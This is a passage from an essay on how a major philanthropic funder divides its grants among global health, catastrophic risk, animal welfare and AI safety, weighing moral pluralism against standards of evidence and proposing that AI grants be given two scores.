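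**Budgets follow the standard of evidence.** Compared with the first rule, this one doubles the money for bed nets and cuts vaccine research from $25 million to $5 million. The vaccine is a long shot, so it has to compete for money with AI safety and pandemic preparedness. The rule would disrupt the real health portfolio in the same way, because the health team also funds long shots, as Karnofsky noted in 2021.

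Open Philanthropy already had one budget of this type. It reserved money for straightforward charity, meaning grants that staff could justify without "highly exotic or speculative claims" or much risk of deceiving themselves. Staff kept this money separate from the near-termist, human-centred bucket because they thought a near-termist trying to do the most good might choose something very unconventional.

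Some AI safety work produces quick feedback. In 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021), Rob Wiblin pointed out that researchers who try to fix a fault in an existing AI system soon learn whether they have succeeded. Berger liked such work and said he was much more excited about tactics that people could try out and improve than about problems they had to solve correctly the first time. But researchers cannot learn from a successful repair how many deaths it will prevent, so the work would still not count as straightforward charity.

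Berger also explained why his team had not named itself after its standard of evidence. "Evident impact" had come about third in a survey on naming the portfolio. He thought the name captured something important, but he saw feedback as a way to improve health and wellbeing, not as the goal. A funder that divides its whole budget by standard of evidence treats a means as the goal.

A standard of evidence also cannot replace the division between humans and animals. Berger told 80,000 Hours that funding for cage-free campaigns had grown more than tenfold because funders could see the early campaigns winning. Under the fourth rule, those campaigns would share a budget with bed nets, and the funder would again have to compare hens with people.

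### Coefficient Giving's four worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* is the funder's current explanation of how it divides its money, and it lists four worldviews in place of the three original buckets:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which generally gives priority to evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which aims to prevent "low-probability but high-impact events" that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential
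- Scientific and Technological Progress, which seeks improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to animals

Only the last is mainly a position on whose interests count. The first describes a standard of evidence as well as a goal, the second a type of event, and the third a way of making progress. One person could accept all four: they might care about hens, want good evidence where it exists, believe that scientific advances compound and fear an AI catastrophe. But nobody could fully combine the positions behind the original buckets, since a person cannot both give animals significant weight and give them none.

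Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its worldviews differ in their theories of change, evidence and timelines for results, as well as in their values. But it says the most compelling reason for dividing its money is moral pluralism, by which it means that people disagree about whose welfare counts and over what timescale, and that there may be no neutral way to decide who is right. It therefore generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, rather than comparing them all on a single scale.

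That is a strong argument for a separate animal budget, and a fair one for separating donors who value the whole future from those who value only people now alive. It is a weak argument for a budget built around a problem, because people with different values can want to solve the same problem. Coefficient Giving rejects the value of saving a life today as a common unit for all moral views. But someone who supports AI safety in order to save present lives can use that unit to value both AI safety and bed nets.

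Moral pluralism would divide the catastrophe portfolio itself. A refuge for 10,000 survivors of a pandemic is almost worthless to one kind of donor but may be the best project in the field to another. Coefficient Giving says it cannot settle this kind of disagreement on neutral grounds, yet both donors' concerns fall within a single worldview.

Coefficient Giving's other reasons for diversifying support a catastrophe budget better. It cites diminishing returns, the ability to change direction, and lessons that carry over between fields, such as from global health to biosecurity. These are good reasons to have experienced teams working on AI, pandemics and malaria, but those teams still have to compare results when they are trying to save the same people. Diminishing returns make that comparison necessary, because a funder has to know when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

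The best argument for keeping AI safety and global health in separate budgets may be an older one about method. Some near-termists distrust calculations that multiply guesses together. Open Philanthropy recognized in 2018 that it could not fairly answer them with another such calculation, because that would assume they were wrong. They need a budget that people who trust speculative estimates cannot redirect whenever an estimate comes out high enough. This argument applies even if everyone agrees about whose lives count.

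### Whether "low-probability" fits

The description of catastrophic risks as "low-probability" does not fit well with what the funder now writes about AI. When Coefficient Giving advertised for grantmakers in spring 2026, it thought there might be only a few years left to make transformative AI go well. That April, its deputy director for global catastrophic risks wrote to his family and friends to explain why he thought AI could transform the world in the coming years and why its current path worried him (Rosenfeld, 2026, *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI*). Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious safety projects, opens with the sentence "The world is not ready for transformative AI."

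None of these statements gives a probability of catastrophe. They do not contradict the definition, because a funder can expect transformative AI very soon and still think a disaster is unlikely. But in October 2025 Open Philanthropy had called human extinction "scarily plausible", and few people would use that phrase for an event they considered remote.

The definition's wording affects who feels able to support the work. Many people refuse to let a one-in-a-million chance of disaster govern their giving but may readily act on a one-in-ten chance, which requires no unusual decision theory. Mentioning low probability in the definition encourages them to treat an AI disaster as improbable, like an asteroid strike.

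"Low-probability" describes one grant's chance of preventing a catastrophe better than it describes the catastrophe itself. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a grant removes a thousandth of that risk, the grant has one chance in 10,000 of preventing the catastrophe. A donor who wants to be fairly sure of helping someone therefore has a reason to buy bed nets instead, even though the danger is not remote. Coefficient Giving could define the worldview by the scale of the harm alone and explain separately that most grants will make no difference.

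### How much speculation a donor accepts

In his reply to Barnes, Ryan Greenblatt suggested that donors divide more over "how far down the crazy train" they are willing to go than over whether future people count. Cotra used this image for following philosophical arguments to increasingly strange conclusions. Greenblatt added that a person's view of future people might itself depend on how far they follow such arguments.

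He supported this with an argument about people alive today. Advanced AI might make their lives more than a thousand times better, for instance by ending ageing, making them far more intelligent or letting them run many copies of themselves. If so, raising the chance of such a future by one percentage point would be worth 83 billion ordinary lives to the 8.3 billion people now alive. If their lives stayed ordinary, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth about 80 million. The calculation counts only people alive now, and the thousandfold difference comes entirely from speculation about technology.

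A future like that would also raise the value of bed nets, because a child saved from malaria could live to enjoy it. Greenblatt's argument therefore makes a clearer case for AI work over raising incomes or helping farm animals than over saving children's lives. He accepted that it was unclear how to weigh keeping people alive until such a future against making sure it arrives. He also thought that someone who cared only about experiences fairly continuous with today's might do better to speed up AI than to make it safer, and that very cheap cryonics might look better still.

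The table gives plausible first choices for donors who count only humans. Each row holds the moral view fixed while the donor accepts more speculation.

| | Wants measured results | Accepts forecasts about AI | Also accepts far stranger possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counts only people now alive** | Bed nets | AI safety, with bed nets close behind | AI safety, faster AI or cryonics |
| **Also counts future generations** | Bed nets or vaccine manufacturing | AI safety or pandemic preparedness | AI safety, refuges or rules for settling space |

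In both rows, AI moves to the top or near it between the first column and the second. The difference between the rows has less effect on whether a donor supports AI safety, though it does affect what else the donor supports. Greenblatt seems to be right on this question.

His proposal also helps explain the original buckets. Open Philanthropy had described longtermism in 2018 as combining considerable weight on people who would not otherwise exist with comfort in making large claims about the distant future. It thought someone could reach longtermist conclusions without the first, but only if they were even more comfortable with such claims. Berger told 80,000 Hours that a theory about future people or the timing of benefits was "very much not how we think about it". His case for global health started from what donors could do, learn from and later confirm.

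Cari Tuna, one of the two main donors, has described a change of mind that fits this account. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), she said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart had been in global health and development. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety but did not fully share their urgency. She was persuaded by watching the evidence of AI progress accumulate and by trusting the people closest to it, rather than by any single argument. She did not mention any change in how she valued future generations.

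But Tuna also told Stanford PACS that her sense of urgency about global health had not diminished. A donor who followed Barnes's reasoning strictly would have asked which of the two causes saved more lives per dollar. Tuna's answer is closer to the attitude behind worldview diversification, which allows a donor to find a new cause compelling without letting it displace an old one.

Greenblatt's proposal works less well as a plan for a budget, because people differ in which speculative ideas they accept, not only in how much speculation they accept. Someone might trust measurements of AI progress and forecasts based on them, yet dismiss the idea of living as many copies. Another person might enjoy arguments about simulated minds but doubt that today's AI systems are leading anywhere. The train metaphor doesn't fit these two people, because it suggests that everyone passes the same stops in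 the same order.

The proposal also leaves out the comparison between species. Two donors who both insist on measured results can still disagree about whether to help hens or children, and tolerating more speculation would not resolve that disagreement.

### What moral stance still decides

Moral stance still matters within the AI budget, because longtermists and donors who count only present lives may disagree about long delays to AI or about preventing the lock-in of bad values. If both groups rely on the same AI team, its staff need to know whose priorities to follow when the two disagree.

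Funders need not set up separate longtermist and near-termist AI teams. Open Philanthropy explained in 2018 that it organized staff around causes partly for a practical reason. Specialists hold most of the knowledge about their own grants and know much less about other fields, so it preferred to give each field a fairly stable budget and let the specialists make most decisions. Someone who can judge a safety laboratory can usually do so for either kind of donor. Two AI teams would compete for the same scarce grantmakers and review many of the same proposals.

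The strength of Barnes's objection also depends on disputed estimates of what AI safety costs per present life saved. Near-termist staff can refuse to pay for AI safety without being inconsistent only if they distrust those estimates or have a better one of their own. Either way, the disagreement is about evidence, and a funder could say so when describing its health budget.

In another reply to Barnes, Arepo argued that people have reasonable options besides caring only about current generations or betting on an astronomical future. Someone can reject that bet and still care a good deal about the next few generations. Such people don't fit naturally into a system with one bucket for the present and another for the far future, but they can easily support an AI safety budget.

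The most workable arrangement is probably a single AI team that gives each grant two scores. One would estimate how many people alive today the grant would save, and the other would estimate its value if future generations count as well. The health team could compare the first score with those of its own grants and contribute when an AI grant did better by a standard of evidence the health team accepted. The longtermists could use the second score, so the AI team would no longer have to present one measure as suitable for everyone.

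Some grants would do very well on one score and badly on the other. Open Philanthropy considered a similar problem in 2018 and was drawn to the "outlier opportunities" principle, which says that a funder should do an unusually large amount of good by one plausible view if it gives up only a modest and ordinary amount by another. In its example, a funder that gives hens a little weight has been putting all its money into cage-free campaigns, then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. The treatment is about a thousand times better than the usual ways of helping people, but less than half as good as the campaigns on the funder's combined scale. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

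An AI team could apply the same principle to a cheap project that mattered enormously to longtermists and hardly at all to anyone else, such as early work on who may claim resources beyond Earth. The project's two scores would be far apart. A test that kept a dangerous model from being released next year would score high on both, so the two kinds of donor could share the cost.
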